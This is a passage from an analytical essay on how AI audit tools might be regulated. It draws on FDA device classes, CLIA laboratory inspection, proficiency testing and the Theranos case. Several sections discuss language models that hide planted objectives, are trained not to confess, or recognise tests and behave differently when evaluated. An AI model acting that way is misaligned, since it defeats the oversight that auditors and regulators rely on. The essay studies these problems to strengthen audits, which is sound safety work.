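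Planted behaviours could also be harder to find than accidental ones. The researchers trained their models not to confess, whereas an accidental behaviour might not be concealed at all. Real training also leaves traces that an auditor is allowed to use. The direction of the bias is therefore uncertain, though planted models are probably too easy a test for the dangerous case of a model that conceals a diffuse objective.

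Developers can reduce the problem by planting behaviours in different ways and reporting the results for each method separately. A regulator could then base its standard on the group that is hardest to detect. If a tool finds 85% of document-trained cases and 31% of the others, an average of 58% describes neither group, and only the 31% is a cautious estimate for an unknown case. As with compiled networks, a failed test is more informative than a passed one, because a tool that misses a behaviour concentrated in a small part of the network is unlikely to find one spread throughout it.

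The better remedy is to collect natural cases, where training produced a behaviour that nobody intended. Developers could preserve the affected versions with a record of the cause. AuditBench's KTO bug created one such case, in which models wrote the user's next message. On a small test designed to provoke this behaviour, the worst-affected model did so in 66.3% of its responses, compared with 0.6% after the repair. The behaviour was easy to see in the output, so it would test only the least demanding claim about an audit tool.

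A collection of natural cases would have its own bias, because it could include only behaviours that someone had found. Studies of prostate cancer that rely on routine biopsies have the same problem. If behavioural testers found every case in the collection, the collection would overstate the sensitivity of behavioural testing and would not show how a probe performs on the cases they missed.

### Models that recognise the test

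A language model can behave differently when its input looks like a test, whereas a tumour does not shed more or less protein because it is in a laboratory. This change in behaviour can invalidate a performance study even if the rest of the study is sound. Barez and colleagues base part of their case for interpretability on this weakness of behavioural testing.

Models can already tell tests from real use to some degree. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish test transcripts from real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, and today's models are considerably more capable. A model must recognise a test to exploit it, though it may recognise one without exploiting it.

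Medicine has weaker versions of this problem and addresses them by moving the measurement into ordinary life. Some patients' blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it, so doctors confirm a high reading with a monitor that the patient wears at home. Athletes who use banned drugs may stop before a scheduled test, so anti-doping agencies test without notice.

An auditor can do something similar by running a probe on recorded conversations from real use, where the model has no test to recognise. This works for behaviour that occurs often. If a model acts on its hidden objective in only 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a sample of 50,000 has about a 61% chance of containing no instance. Privacy rules may also limit which conversations an outside auditor can see.

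Another argument for interpretability is that activations are harder to disguise than answers, because ordinary training rewards a model for its output and puts no direct pressure on its activations. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the relevant activity is present during the audit. That assumption can fail, as it did with AuditBench's model that flatters only Anthropic researchers. The interpretability tools that read activations did so on 50 generic prompts that did not contain the trigger, and none of the interpretability tools helped the agent find the behaviour. Having the target write the user's messages exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of the models with the milder concealment training. A probe could likewise miss an objective that a model pursued only outside tests.

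Auditors can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being evaluated, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7. Hua and colleagues tested this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). They trained a model to add type hints, which are annotations in code, more often when it believed it was being evaluated. They then shifted its activations in a direction computed from the model before this training, and it wrote code as though it were in ordinary use. The result is encouraging, but the behaviour was harmless and the researchers had planted it, so the objection about artificial models applies too.

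A performance study should therefore include models that hide their behaviour when they recognise a test, and report the tool's sensitivity on them separately. Suppose a tool finds 90% of the models that do not recognise the audit and 20% of those that do. If a quarter of the models with hidden objectives recognise it, the overall sensitivity is 72.5%. If three-quarters do, it is 37.5%. The overall sensitivity would depend on the mix of models in the study, and nobody knows the mix among real models. Most of the models the tool missed would also be those most able to conceal what they are doing.

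## Choosing how much evidence to demand before the tool is used

No performance study can include every way a model might conceal an objective, so a regulator has to decide how much evidence is enough before anyone relies on a tool. The FDA faces the same decision with every medical device. It asks for more evidence when a device's errors could do more harm, and what the maker has to prove depends on the route to market.

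### Risk classes and reasonable assurance

General controls, listed in the Code of Federal Regulations, apply to every device the FDA regulates. They include registration with the agency, record-keeping and a ban on misbranded products. Class I devices need nothing more. Class II devices also need special controls, which the FDA writes for a particular type of device and which may include a performance standard or a required kind of study. Class III devices need individual approval.

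The FDA sometimes knows too little about a device to say which controls would be enough. Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), such a device belongs in class III if it sustains life, is of substantial importance in preventing harm to health, or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury, and in class I otherwise. The same lack of knowledge can therefore put a device in the strictest class or the most lenient one, depending on the harm its errors could cause. This rule would matter a lot for audit tools, because researchers know little about their accuracy.

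In every class the aim is "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. Under section 860.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a device is safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as directed. The manufacturer has to supply the evidence, and the FDA may rely only on "valid scientific evidence". The regulation accepts five kinds, and each has a plausible counterpart for an audit tool:

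| Evidence the regulation accepts | Possible counterpart for an audit tool |
|---|---|
| Well-controlled investigations | Blind audits of planted, sham-trained and untouched models, with and without the tool |
| Partially controlled studies | Audits of planted-behaviour models only, with and without the tool, as in AuditBench |
| Trials without matched controls | Audits of planted-behaviour models with the tool only |
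| Well-documented case histories by qualified experts | Detailed accounts of real investigations, including those that found nothing |
| Reports of significant experience with a marketed device | Records of what the tool flagged and missed over several releases |

The FDA does not accept isolated case reports, unsupported opinions or reports too thin to evaluate as evidence that a device is safe or effective, but it may use them to identify a device whose safety or effectiveness is questionable. If regulators applied the same rule to audits, one auditor's story of finding a hidden objective with a dictionary of features would not help to get the tool accepted, but a story of missing one could be a reason to look at the tool again.

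Under the FDA regulation, evidence of effectiveness should come mainly from well-controlled investigations, though the agency can accept other kinds where that requirement does not reasonably fit the device. The regulation describes several types of control, and one worth copying is the placebo, an ineffective device that people use under the same conditions. Auditors who receive a dictionary of features may find more simply because having it encourages them to search for longer. Testing a dictionary with shuffled labels would show how much of the improvement comes from that.

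The regulation also requires the device in the study to have a standardised composition or design and standardised performance. Audit tools don't fit this requirement well, because rebuilding one can change its results. A developer could test several builds in the study.

### Four routes to market

The review times in the table are averages for applications the FDA received in the year to September 2024, and come from its *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026). The fees are the standard rates for fiscal year 2027, and are from its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*.

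| Route | Question for the FDA | Typical evidence for a diagnostic test | Average time to a decision | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Is it as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market? | Analytical studies and a comparison with the existing test or a reference standard | 157 days | $28,653 |
| De Novo | Would general or special controls be enough for this new kind of device? | Analytical studies, a clinical study and proposed special controls | 248 days | $191,020 |
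| PMA | Is there reasonable assurance that this particular device is safe and effective? | A large clinical study and manufacturing data | 320 days | $636,732 |
| Emergency use authorisation | In a declared emergency, is it reasonable to believe that the device may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks? | Whatever the maker can gather quickly, sometimes a few dozen samples | Days to months | None |

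The 510(k) average covers only the FDA's diagnostics office, while the De Novo and PMA averages cover devices of every kind. About half of the 510(k) time is spent waiting for the company to answer questions. The averages also leave out the time a company spends collecting its evidence, and collecting it usually costs far more than the fee. The FDA's PMA average includes refusals as well as approvals. The 23 devices approved through PMA in the first half of 2026 took nearly 599 days on average, though a few outliers raised the figure, according to MedTech Dive (2026).

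De Novo requests also succeeded less often than 510(k) applications. The diagnostics office found 96% of the 510(k) tests it ruled on to be equivalent, but that figure omits applications that companies withdrew or abandoned. Counting those, it cleared 187 of the 240 applications it accepted for review, or 78%. The FDA granted 29 of 72 De Novo requests, or 40%.

Fujirebio took its Lumipulse blood test for Alzheimer's through the 510(k) route, using its own spinal-fluid test as the existing device for comparison. The spinal-fluid test had gone through the De Novo route because nothing comparable was on sale. The FDA granted the request for that test in 2022, based on 292 stored samples. PET scans showed plaques in 97% of the people with a positive result and no plaques in 84% of those with a negative one.

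Cologuard, a stool test for bowel cancer, needed premarket approval (PMA). In one study it found 92% of the cancers, while an older stool test found 74% but flagged fewer people who had no advanced disease (5% against 13%). In April 2020, Cellex's test became the first COVID-19 antibody test to receive an emergency authorisation. It was positive in 120 of 128 samples from infected patients and negative in 240 of 250 others.

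### Which class an audit tool would fall in

An audit tool that clears models for release would belong in class III, because its purpose is to prevent harm to the public and a wrong clearance would expose the public to a dangerous model. A tool that ranks transcripts for people to read could go in class I or II if its label states that a low score does not clear anything.

A tool that only prompts further tests is harder to place, because a developer might mean two different things by that description. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective. A behavioural audit finds 60% of them and a probe finds 80%, and the two methods make their errors independently.

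| Procedure | Hidden objectives missed |
|---|---|
| Behavioural audit of every model, no probe | 20 |
| Both methods on every model, with an investigation if either raises an alarm | 4 |
| Probe on every model, behavioural audit only for the models it flags | 26 |

In both procedures with a probe, a positive probe result leads to more testing. But a developer that uses the probe to decide which models to test further misses more than it would without a probe, even though the probe is the more sensitive of the two methods. Selecting models this way is tempting because it reduces the number of behavioural audits from 1,000 to about 88 if the probe has a specificity of 95%.

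Assuming independent errors is generous, since both methods may miss a well-concealed objective. If the probe missed only models that the behavioural audit would also miss, using both on every model would miss 10, and using the probe first would miss 20. So probing first can never find more than the behavioural audit alone.

The class should therefore depend on what happens after a negative result. A tool that adds to existing tests could go in class II, with a special control requiring the developer to run the other tests regardless of its result. A tool whose result determines whether those tests are run belongs in class III, whatever its label says. Someone would have to check how developers actually use the tool, because a team that has seen fifty clean scores in a row may start to skip the slower tests.

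### Substantial equivalence and drift

No audit tool has been through a process like this, so the first applicant would have nothing to compare its tool with and would need the De Novo or PMA route. Later applicants could use the accepted tool as their predicate, the existing device that a new one is compared with in a 510(k) submission. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), if the FDA finds the new device substantially equivalent to its predicate, it puts both in the same class under the same requirements. Otherwise, the new device goes into class III.

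To be substantially equivalent, a device must have the same intended use as its predicate. It must also have the same technology, or a different technology that raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. Defenders argue that the system is efficient and predictable because makers of familiar products do not have to prove the basic science again.

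The weakness is that the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Suppose a test finds 95% of cases, and a reviewer accepts each new test if it seems about as good as the last. If detection falls by 2 percentage points each time, the fifth new test finds 85%. It misses 15 cases in every 100 where the original missed 5, though no reviewer approved a large drop.

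Small declines are hard to detect statistically. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 93% would need about 2,200 people with the disease for each test. The Lumipulse study had 255. Detecting the whole fall from 95% to 85% would take only about 140 for each test. Both numbers are smaller when the same people take both tests, but detecting the small fall still takes far more people. A regulator could therefore prevent most of this drift with fairly small studies by requiring every new test to be compared with the original, or by setting a fixed minimum.

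Drift is also less likely when the maker compares its test with a reference standard, as Fujirebio did with PET scans, because reviewers can then see the test's sensitivity. Drift is most likely when the predicate is the only comparator, as would usually be the case in audits of deployed models.

AI medical devices already have chains of this kind. In a 2023 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate with no AI in it. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device in a chain to the next. The researchers considered this a safety concern but did not measure whether accuracy had fallen along the chains, so the study shows that the conditions for drift exist but not how much drift has occurred.

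Audit tools would be harder to compare than diagnostic tests, because a laboratory can run an old test and a new one on the same blood, but a probe trained on one model cannot be used on another. A developer would have to build a probe for the older model by the new procedure, then compare it with the old probe on that model. A regulator could keep a permanent collection of models with planted behaviours for these comparisons and fix the minimum sensitivity in advance. It would have to add new models regularly, because a tool can keep its score on old models while getting worse on current ones.

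### The antibody tests of 2020

On 16 March 2020 the FDA announced that companies could sell COVID-19 antibody tests without authorisation if they checked the tests themselves, notified the agency and stated on the label that the FDA had not reviewed them. Antibody tests detect the immune response to an infection, so they can show that someone has had COVID-19 but are a poor way to diagnose a current case. The FDA's reasoning was similar to that behind a low-risk classification, since doctors were not supposed to use the results as the sole basis for a diagnosis.

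More than 100 tests were soon on sale. By early May the FDA had authorised only 12, and some sellers had falsely claimed FDA approval. Researchers in San Francisco compared a dozen tests on blood taken before the pandemic and found specificities between 84% and 100%.

Meanwhile, governments and employers had begun to discuss whether people could return to work on the basis of a positive result. A false positive would then lead someone with no immunity to believe they were protected. The chemistry of the tests was the same as in March, but the proposed use was riskier. If 5% of the population has had the disease, only 23% of the positive results from a test with 90% sensitivity and 84% specificity are correct.

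On 4 May the FDA reversed its policy. It gave companies ten business days to apply for an emergency authorisation and set minimums of 90% for sensitivity and 95% for specificity. The hypothetical audit tool in the calculation of predictive value has the same figures, so at a prevalence of 5%, about half of the positive results from a test that only just met the minimums would be wrong. The FDA suggested confirming a positive result with a second, different test. If the errors of the two tests are independent, 94% of the results that are positive on both tests would be correct.

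Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, and his colleague Timothy Stenzel later wrote that the March policy was flawed and that the agency should not have let the tests onto the market without authorisation.

AI developers today are in much the same position as test makers were in March 2020, except that they don't have to notify anyone. They choose their own audit tools, check them privately and decide how much weight to give the results. The tools may also have begun with modest purposes, such as research, and gradually come to be used in release decisions.

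The episode also suggests what a quick minimum standard could look like. The National Cancer Institute checked many of the antibody tests for the FDA with a panel of 30 positive and 80 negative samples. A perfect result on this panel shows, with 95% confidence, that a test has a sensitivity of at least about 90% and a specificity of at least about 96%. For AI audit tools, researchers could build 30 models with planted behaviours that differ enough to count as independent cases, but 80 independent ordinary models would be harder to assemble.

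Emergency authorisation would suit audit tools in one respect, because the FDA can revoke it as evidence accumulates. But the emergencies can last a long time. Emergo by UL's *US FDA issues 2025 annual report* reports nine emergency authorisations in 2025, all related to COVID-19.

### Examining a device like a doctor

An antibody test has one kind of input and a fixed set of results. A generative AI device, such as a chatbot that answers patients' questions, can receive any text and may answer the same question differently on another day. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026, asks the public how to regulate such devices. It is a discussion paper, not even draft guidance, and the FDA left open whether current law would allow the ideas in it.

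The FDA takes medical training as its model. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency's acknowledgement that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input that the device might encounter". Nobody tests medical students on every possible patient either, but they sit examinations on a sample of medicine, practise under supervision and undergo further checks during their careers.

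For a device, the examination would use benchmarks for clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication and how well performance carries over to different populations. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the maker would fix the scope of the tests, scoring rules, expert judges and pass mark in advance.

The next stage would be supervised use or something close to it. This could include running the device on past cases, having it talk to actors playing patients, and shadow deployment, in which the device handles real cases but nobody acts on its answers. Hall Render notes that the FDA does not suggest that every device would need a prospective trial. After release, the maker might periodically repeat the benchmarks and have clinicians review samples of the device's work.

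The FDA also has to choose a pass mark. It suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician, and in some cases judging the clinician and device together.

The agency's most important question is whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The U.S. Code already requires the FDA to consider this trade-off when it decides how much evidence of effectiveness to demand for a PMA. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that, in her experience, the agency has been reluctant to make this trade. She also objects that the FDA does not explain how makers should set requirements for a device whose outputs vary, although the pass marks would have to come from those requirements.

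Lawyers disagree about how much of this would need new legislation. Lenz thinks the checks before sale fit existing processes and only the monitoring might need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) concludes that the whole approach would almost certainly require changes to the statute.

The FDA proposes to rank devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Lenz lists four levels of independence, from offering information to acting without supervision. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency has not explained how the ranking relates to classes I, II and III. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses,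 supports the ranking with refinements. The FDA had received more than 500 comments when RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, published its summary, *GenAI*.

These ideas remain untested, since no medical device on the US market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive.

Some audit tools raise the same problem, because nobody could test an activation oracle, or the agent that Sheshadri and colleagues used as an auditor, on every input. An examination using unseen models with planted behaviours would suit these tools quite well. An outside body would have to keep the models secret and replace them often, because developers would otherwise build their tools around the examination.

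The comparison with doctors is weaker because audit tools' abilities are less even. Human medical skills tend to develop together, so a doctor who passes a broad examination has probably learned enough to cope with similar cases that were not on it. The best tool in AuditBench did far better on behaviours planted with documents than on those planted with conversations, so a tool's pass on one set of questions may be a poor guide to how it will do on the next.

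Supervised practice also depends on a supervisor who can recognise a mistake. A senior doctor often can, and the patient's later illness or recovery is a further check. If a tool in shadow deployment clears a release candidate that has a hidden objective, the human auditors may have missed it too, and no later event may reveal the error. A pilot can show whether the tool is practical and how many false alarms it raises, but it will be slow to reveal misses.

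Finally, matching the median human is a useful standard only if the median human is good enough. Patients already accept the care of an average doctor, but if the average human auditor found 30% of hidden objectives, a tool that matched that would still miss 70%. For audit tools, a fixed minimum sensitivity would be safer than a human comparator, at least when a negative result is used to support releasing a model.

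Covington also reports that, under the FDA's approach, the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device rather than the general-purpose model inside it. The same principle would apply to an AI auditor. The agent in AuditBench ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the same tools with a different model would be a different auditor that needs its own evaluation.

### Should models need approval too?

Some people want the government to approve the most capable AI models themselves before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) opens its case for this with a liquid medicine that an American company sold for throat infections in 1937. The company's laboratory had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but it contained a poison and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

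*Certified Safe* proposes regulating AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission to train any model that uses more than a certain amount of computation. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The regulator would then check the results and state the conditions for release. The paper lists creating reliable experiments for each requirement among the main difficulties, and recommends that agencies, companies and researchers improve their evaluation methods before such a system begins.

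Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's power over drugs, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they argue that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, the risks may spread beyond the system's users, and many companies help build and deploy the system. They do not rule approval out, and they expect better testing and experience with other kinds of regulation to make it more workable.

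AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes a position between these two. The institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that approval works best for a particular application, because a regulator can say what the application is supposed to do. For a general-purpose model, listing the possible harms in advance may be impossible. The report also quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who think licensing would lead to technological stagnation.

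The objections about defining the product and predicting its harms are weaker for audit tools than for models. An audit tool is an application with a stated purpose, and it does harm mainly through wrong results, which researchers can count by running the tool on models they have prepared. Some uncertainty remains, because nobody can list every hidden behaviour a tool might have to find. But a regulator can approve the tool only for the kinds of behaviour covered in the study, whereas it cannot limit a general-purpose model to the harms that testers thought of.

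The AI Now Institute credits the FDA with creating much of what the public knows about drugs, because companies had to do the research before they could sell anything. This argument applies even more strongly to audit tools than to models. Audit tools need a similar incentive because researchers have good reasons to publish the hidden behaviours their tools found but few reasons to publish a false-alarm rate, which is the figure most obviously missing from AuditBench. The institute also insists that regulators judge whether a product works, not only whether it is safe, and for an audit tool these are nearly the same question.

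The FDA's power, however, comes from its control over sales. A developer that builds a tool for its own use, like a laboratory that develops its own test, doesn't sell the tool, so a ban on selling unapproved tools would not affect it. A regulator would need to control something else, most obviously the evidence. It could refuse to count an audit result in a release decision unless the tool had qualified for that purpose, as the FDA does with its development tools for drugs and devices. This would require a body with authority to review release decisions.

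Thierer and Chilson's worry about stagnation also partly applies to audit tools. Many audit methods come from academic groups and non-profits that have nothing to sell and could not pay for a PMA, even at the reduced small-business fee of $159,183. If only large developers could afford approval, the companies under audit would own the approved tools. The AI Now Institute warns that the FDA's reliance on industry fees gives companies leverage over the agency. An agency that certifies audit tools might likewise collect fees from the developers whose models the tools examine. Public funding for the studies, or a shared collection of test models, would reduce both problems.

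Time would be the most practical obstacle. Anthropic released two major models three weeks apart in September 2026, and a De Novo review takes about eight months. A regulator could not keep up if it had to review a newly trained probe for each model. If it qualified the procedure for building probes instead, the developer would only have to show before each release that the new probe passes a fixed set of tests.

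The order of approval also matters. If a government required models to pass an audit before release but had not checked the audit tools, it would be relying on results of unknown value. The laboratory in 1937 may well have measured flavour and fragrance accurately, but those measurements did not show whether the drug was safe. A regulator therefore has to establish which tools provide interpretability evidence before it can approve models based on that evidence, but it could start approving tools without any system for approving models.

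## Checking the laboratory that runs the test

Approving an audit tool would not ensure that auditors use it well, just as approving the HIV swab did not make untrained users as accurate as trained staff. For diagnostic tests, CLIA deals with this problem by regulating who may run a test in a laboratory, how they check their work and what happens when they do it badly. CMS has stated that CLIA does not cover clinical validity.

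### Sorting tests by difficulty

A laboratory's duties depend on how hard its tests are to perform. Under eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*, the simplest tests are "waived", including tests that the FDA has cleared for home use and tests so simple that an error is very unlikely. Officials score every other test from 1 to 3 on seven criteria and add up the scores. A total of 12 or less makes the test moderately complex, and a higher total makes it highly complex.

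The scale transfers to audit tools without much trouble. Here is a rough scoring of two methods, a probe that comes ready-made with a fixed cut-off and a search through a dictionary of features:

| Criterion | Ready-made probe | Dictionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge needed | 2 | 3 |
| Training and experience | 2 | 3 |
| Preparation of materials | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty of the steps | 1 | 2 |
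| Availability of calibration, control and proficiency samples | 3 | 3 |
| Troubleshooting and maintenance | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretation and judgement | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 19 |

Both methods rate as highly complex, the probe only narrowly. If an outside body supplied stable control models, the probe's score on that criterion would fall to 1 and its total to 11, which is moderate complexity. The dictionary search would still be highly complex because so much depends on the person doing it.

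A test that nobody has scored for complexity counts as highly complex until someone asks for a ruling. A regulator of AI auditors could use the same default, since most AI auditing methods are new.

Laboratories that run only waived tests need a certificate of waiver and must follow the manufacturer's instructions. Others start with a registration certificate, which lets a laboratory test patients' samples before it has been inspected. After an inspection, they receive a certificate of compliance if the government inspected them, or a certificate of accreditation if a private non-profit body approved by CMS did. Doctors who examine certain samples under a microscope during a patient's visit have a separate certificate.

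CLIA exempts research laboratories that do not report results on individual patients. An interpretability team could have a similar exemption until someone uses its findings about a particular model to decide whether to release that model.

### Staff, inspectors and penalties

The director of a laboratory that runs highly complex tests normally needs a medical degree or a doctorate, along with relevant certification or experience. CMS published the main regulations in 1992 but phased in the board certification requirement for directors with doctorates. The Federal Register's *Medicare, Medicaid, and CLIA Programs* (2003) ended that phase-in. Interpretability has no equivalent of board certification, so nobody would qualify if a regulator required it immediately.

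About every two years, inspectors visit laboratories that do more than waived testing. They read the quality-control records, watch staff work and check that the laboratory investigated its own failures. Many laboratories choose a private accreditor, so CMS also has to check the accreditors. It sends its own inspectors to a sample of accredited laboratories and calculates a "rate of disparity", the share of those laboratories with serious problems that the accreditor missed.

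The regulations illustrate this with 200 laboratories, of which government inspectors find 60 out of compliance. The accreditor had reported comparable problems in 22 of the 60 and missed the other 38, so its rate of missed failures is 38 ÷ 200, or 19%. A rate of 20% triggers a review of the accreditor, so this one would not face an automatic review even though it missed 63% of the failing laboratories. CMS can still open a review if it sees widespread problems. But anyone copying this rule for AI auditors should divide by the number of failures rather than the number of inspections, because dividing by inspections gives a low rate whenever most laboratories are sound.

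When CMS finds a serious violation, it can impose a plan of correction, put a monitor in the laboratory or fine it. The regulations set fines at $3,050 to $10,000 per day or per violation when patients are in immediate danger, and $50 to $3,000 otherwise, before adjustments for inflation. CMS can also suspend, limit or revoke the laboratory's certificate. A laboratory that loses its certificate cannot test patients and loses its Medicare payments, which is a much bigger threat than the fines. Intentional violations can lead to prison.

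When a laboratory violates the rules, CMS can demand a list of its clients within ten days and write to them about the violation. A similar power would be useful in AI auditing. If an auditor turned out to have run its tools incorrectly for a year, every developer and regulator that had relied on its results would need to know, since some of the audited models would still be in use.

### Five samples, three times a year

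Inspectors can see whether a laboratory follows its procedures, but they learn less about whether its results are correct, which proficiency testing checks. An approved organiser sends the laboratory samples without revealing their true values, then grades the results. eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty* requires at least five samples per event and at least three events a year in bacteriology, and most other fields follow the same pattern. The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, explains that the requirement covers only a set list of common tests. For other tests, a laboratory must verify its accuracy in another way at least twice a year.

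The pass mark in eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* is usually 80%. For blood groups and compatibility testing it is 100%, because one mismatched transfusion can kill. A laboratory that skips a testing event without a good reason scores zero. After one failure, the laboratory must retrain its staff and keep a written record of how it responded. Two failures in a row, or two in any three events, count as unsuccessful participation, and CMS can then impose sanctions.

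Five samples are very few. If an auditor has the same probability p of being right about each sample, independently, the probability of passing is

P(pass) = 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

An auditor who is right 70% of the time passes 53% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time passes 92% of the time. The rule about repeated failures makes up for some of this weakness:

| Chance of a right answer on each sample | Passes one event | Avoids two failures in a year of three events |
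|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 70% | 53% | 54% |
| 80% | 74% | 83% |
| 90% | 92% | 98% |
| 95% | 98% | 99.8% |

Under this scheme, a laboratory that gets three in ten results wrong can go on testing patients for some time. Applied to auditors, the scheme would catch nearly everyone who was guessing within a year, but only about half of those who were right 70% of the time. After two years, about 76% of the auditors who were right 70% of the time would have failed at least two of three consecutive events, along with about 5% of those who were right 90% of the time.

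Grading all 15 samples together at the end of the year, with a pass mark of 12, would better separate weak auditors from strong ones. Only 30% of the 70% auditors would pass, compared with 54% under the existing rule, though the pass rate for the 90% auditors would also fall, from 98% to 94%. A larger test would work better still. With 50 samples and a pass mark of 40, about 8% of the 70% auditors and 99% of the 90% auditors would pass.

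Proficiency testing of people who read Pap smears (slides of cervical cells) is the closest precedent for interpretability work, because a smear's result depends on the reader's judgement. Each reader takes an individual test every year, with at most two hours to read ten slides, and needs 90% to pass. Someone who fails twice must retrain, and the laboratory must have all their new slides re-examined. If they fail a third test, which has 20 slides, they must stop reading slides until they have completed 35 hours of education and passed a retest.

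The scoring also penalises a missed cancer more than a false alarm. A senior reader who calls a healthy slide cancerous loses all ten points for that slide and can still pass with 90, but one who calls a cancer healthy loses 15 and fails with 85. A test for auditors who clear models for release could weight its marks the same way, since missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a safe one.

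### A proficiency test for auditors

An organiser could run a similar scheme for interpretability using models with planted behaviours. It would start from several base models, prepare the same mix of planted, sham-trained and untouched copies as a good performance study, and then confirm that the planted models show their behaviours. Under CLIA, "referee laboratories" with good records establish the right answers for a batch of samples. Experienced auditors who knew how the models had been made could do the equivalent.

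Each auditor would receive five models and a deadline. They would use the same tools and staff as they do for clients, and report for each model whether they found a hidden behaviour and what it was. The organiser would mark the reports and publish the scores. CLIA already requires laboratories to authorise the public release of their proficiency results.

A blood laboratory's score mostly reflects whether it measured the right amount of a substance. An AI audit laboratory tested on models with planted behaviours would be scored against each model's actual condition, so its score would also be some evidence of clinical validity, which CLIA does not assess. That evidence would cover only behaviours that somebody can plant.

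AuditBench suggests that many auditors would find such a test hard. With the best tool, its agent found the planted behaviour in 58% of audits, even though it could make up to ten guesses about each model. An auditor with that success rate would pass a test with five planted models about 30% of the time.

The organiser would have to make the number of planted models unpredictable. If an auditor knew that a set usually contained four planted models and one clean one, they could flag all five without examining them and score 80%. If each model had an even chance of being clean, flagging all five would score at least 80% only 19% of the time. This strategy would almost always fail if the auditor also had to describe the planted behaviour correctly.

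The rules reproduced by FindLaw mostly prohibit subtler ways that laboratories have found to cheat. Laboratories must test the samples as part of their normal workload, with the same staff and methods they use for patients, and both the analyst and the director must sign a statement that this was done. Staff may not discuss results with other laboratories before the deadline or send the samples elsewhere for a second opinion. If a laboratory intentionally sends samples elsewhere, CMS can revoke its certificate for at least a year.

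Staff also may not test a sample more times than they would test a patient's. This rule matters more for audits, because an AI agent can repeat an audit a hundred times overnight. Suppose an auditor who is right 70% of the time runs three independent audits of each model and reports the majority answer. They will then be right 78% of the time, and their chance of passing will rise from 53% to 70%, but their clients will still get a single audit that is right 70% of the time.

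Some problems arise only with models. A laboratory uses up its blood samples, but an auditor could keep a copy of every test model and train tools on it, so the organiser would need new models for every event. An auditor could also compare a test model with the public model it was built from to see which parts had changed, which is impossible when a client's model wasn't built from a public one. The organiser could prevent this comparison by giving auditors access to the activations but not the full weights, though that would also rule out some legitimate methods.

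The best protection is to keep the auditor from knowing that it is being tested. Houston's forensic laboratory, for example, mixes mock cases into its ordinary caseload. A cooperating developer could similarly submit a model with a planted behaviour as though it were a release candidate. But few developers commission audits, and an experienced auditor may notice that the supposed release candidate is an old open model with a new name.

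### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. From 2013 it sold tests to customers in Walgreens pharmacies. It offered more than 200 tests, almost all laboratory-developed. By the time its troubles became public, the FDA had cleared only one, for a herpes virus, although Theranos did have a CLIA certificate.

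A state inspector visited Theranos's California laboratory in December 2013 and found only minor faults. According to *Bad Blood*, by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter John Carreyrou, the company did not show the inspector the room with its own devices.

Proficiency testing should have exposed the problem. In early 2014 staff tested some proficiency samples on both the company's device, the Edison, and conventional machines. Former employees told Carreyrou that the results differed for vitamin D, thyroid hormones and a prostate cancer marker, and that managers then told them to report only the results from the conventional machines. The company's lawyers disputed that this was improper, arguing that no other laboratory used its technology, so there was no group to compare it with. That March an employee, Tyler Shultz, raised the matter with New York regulators under a false name.

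In September 2015 another former employee, Erika Cheung, wrote to CMS. Federal inspectors arrived that month and examined the quality-control records, which inspectors had not done during the 2013 visit. They found five serious violations. One put patients in immediate danger, because the laboratory had reported 81 results of the clotting test used to adjust warfarin doses even though its controls were failing. Control samples on the Edison had fallen outside the acceptable range about 29% of the time in October 2014.

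The laboratory's director for part of this period was a dermatologist with no board certification in laboratory medicine. He later testified that he had visited only twice.

In 2016, Theranos withdrew two years of results from its Edison blood-testing devices. That July, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) revoked its laboratory's certificate and barred its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, for two years from owning or running a laboratory. A jury convicted her in 2022 of defrauding investors.

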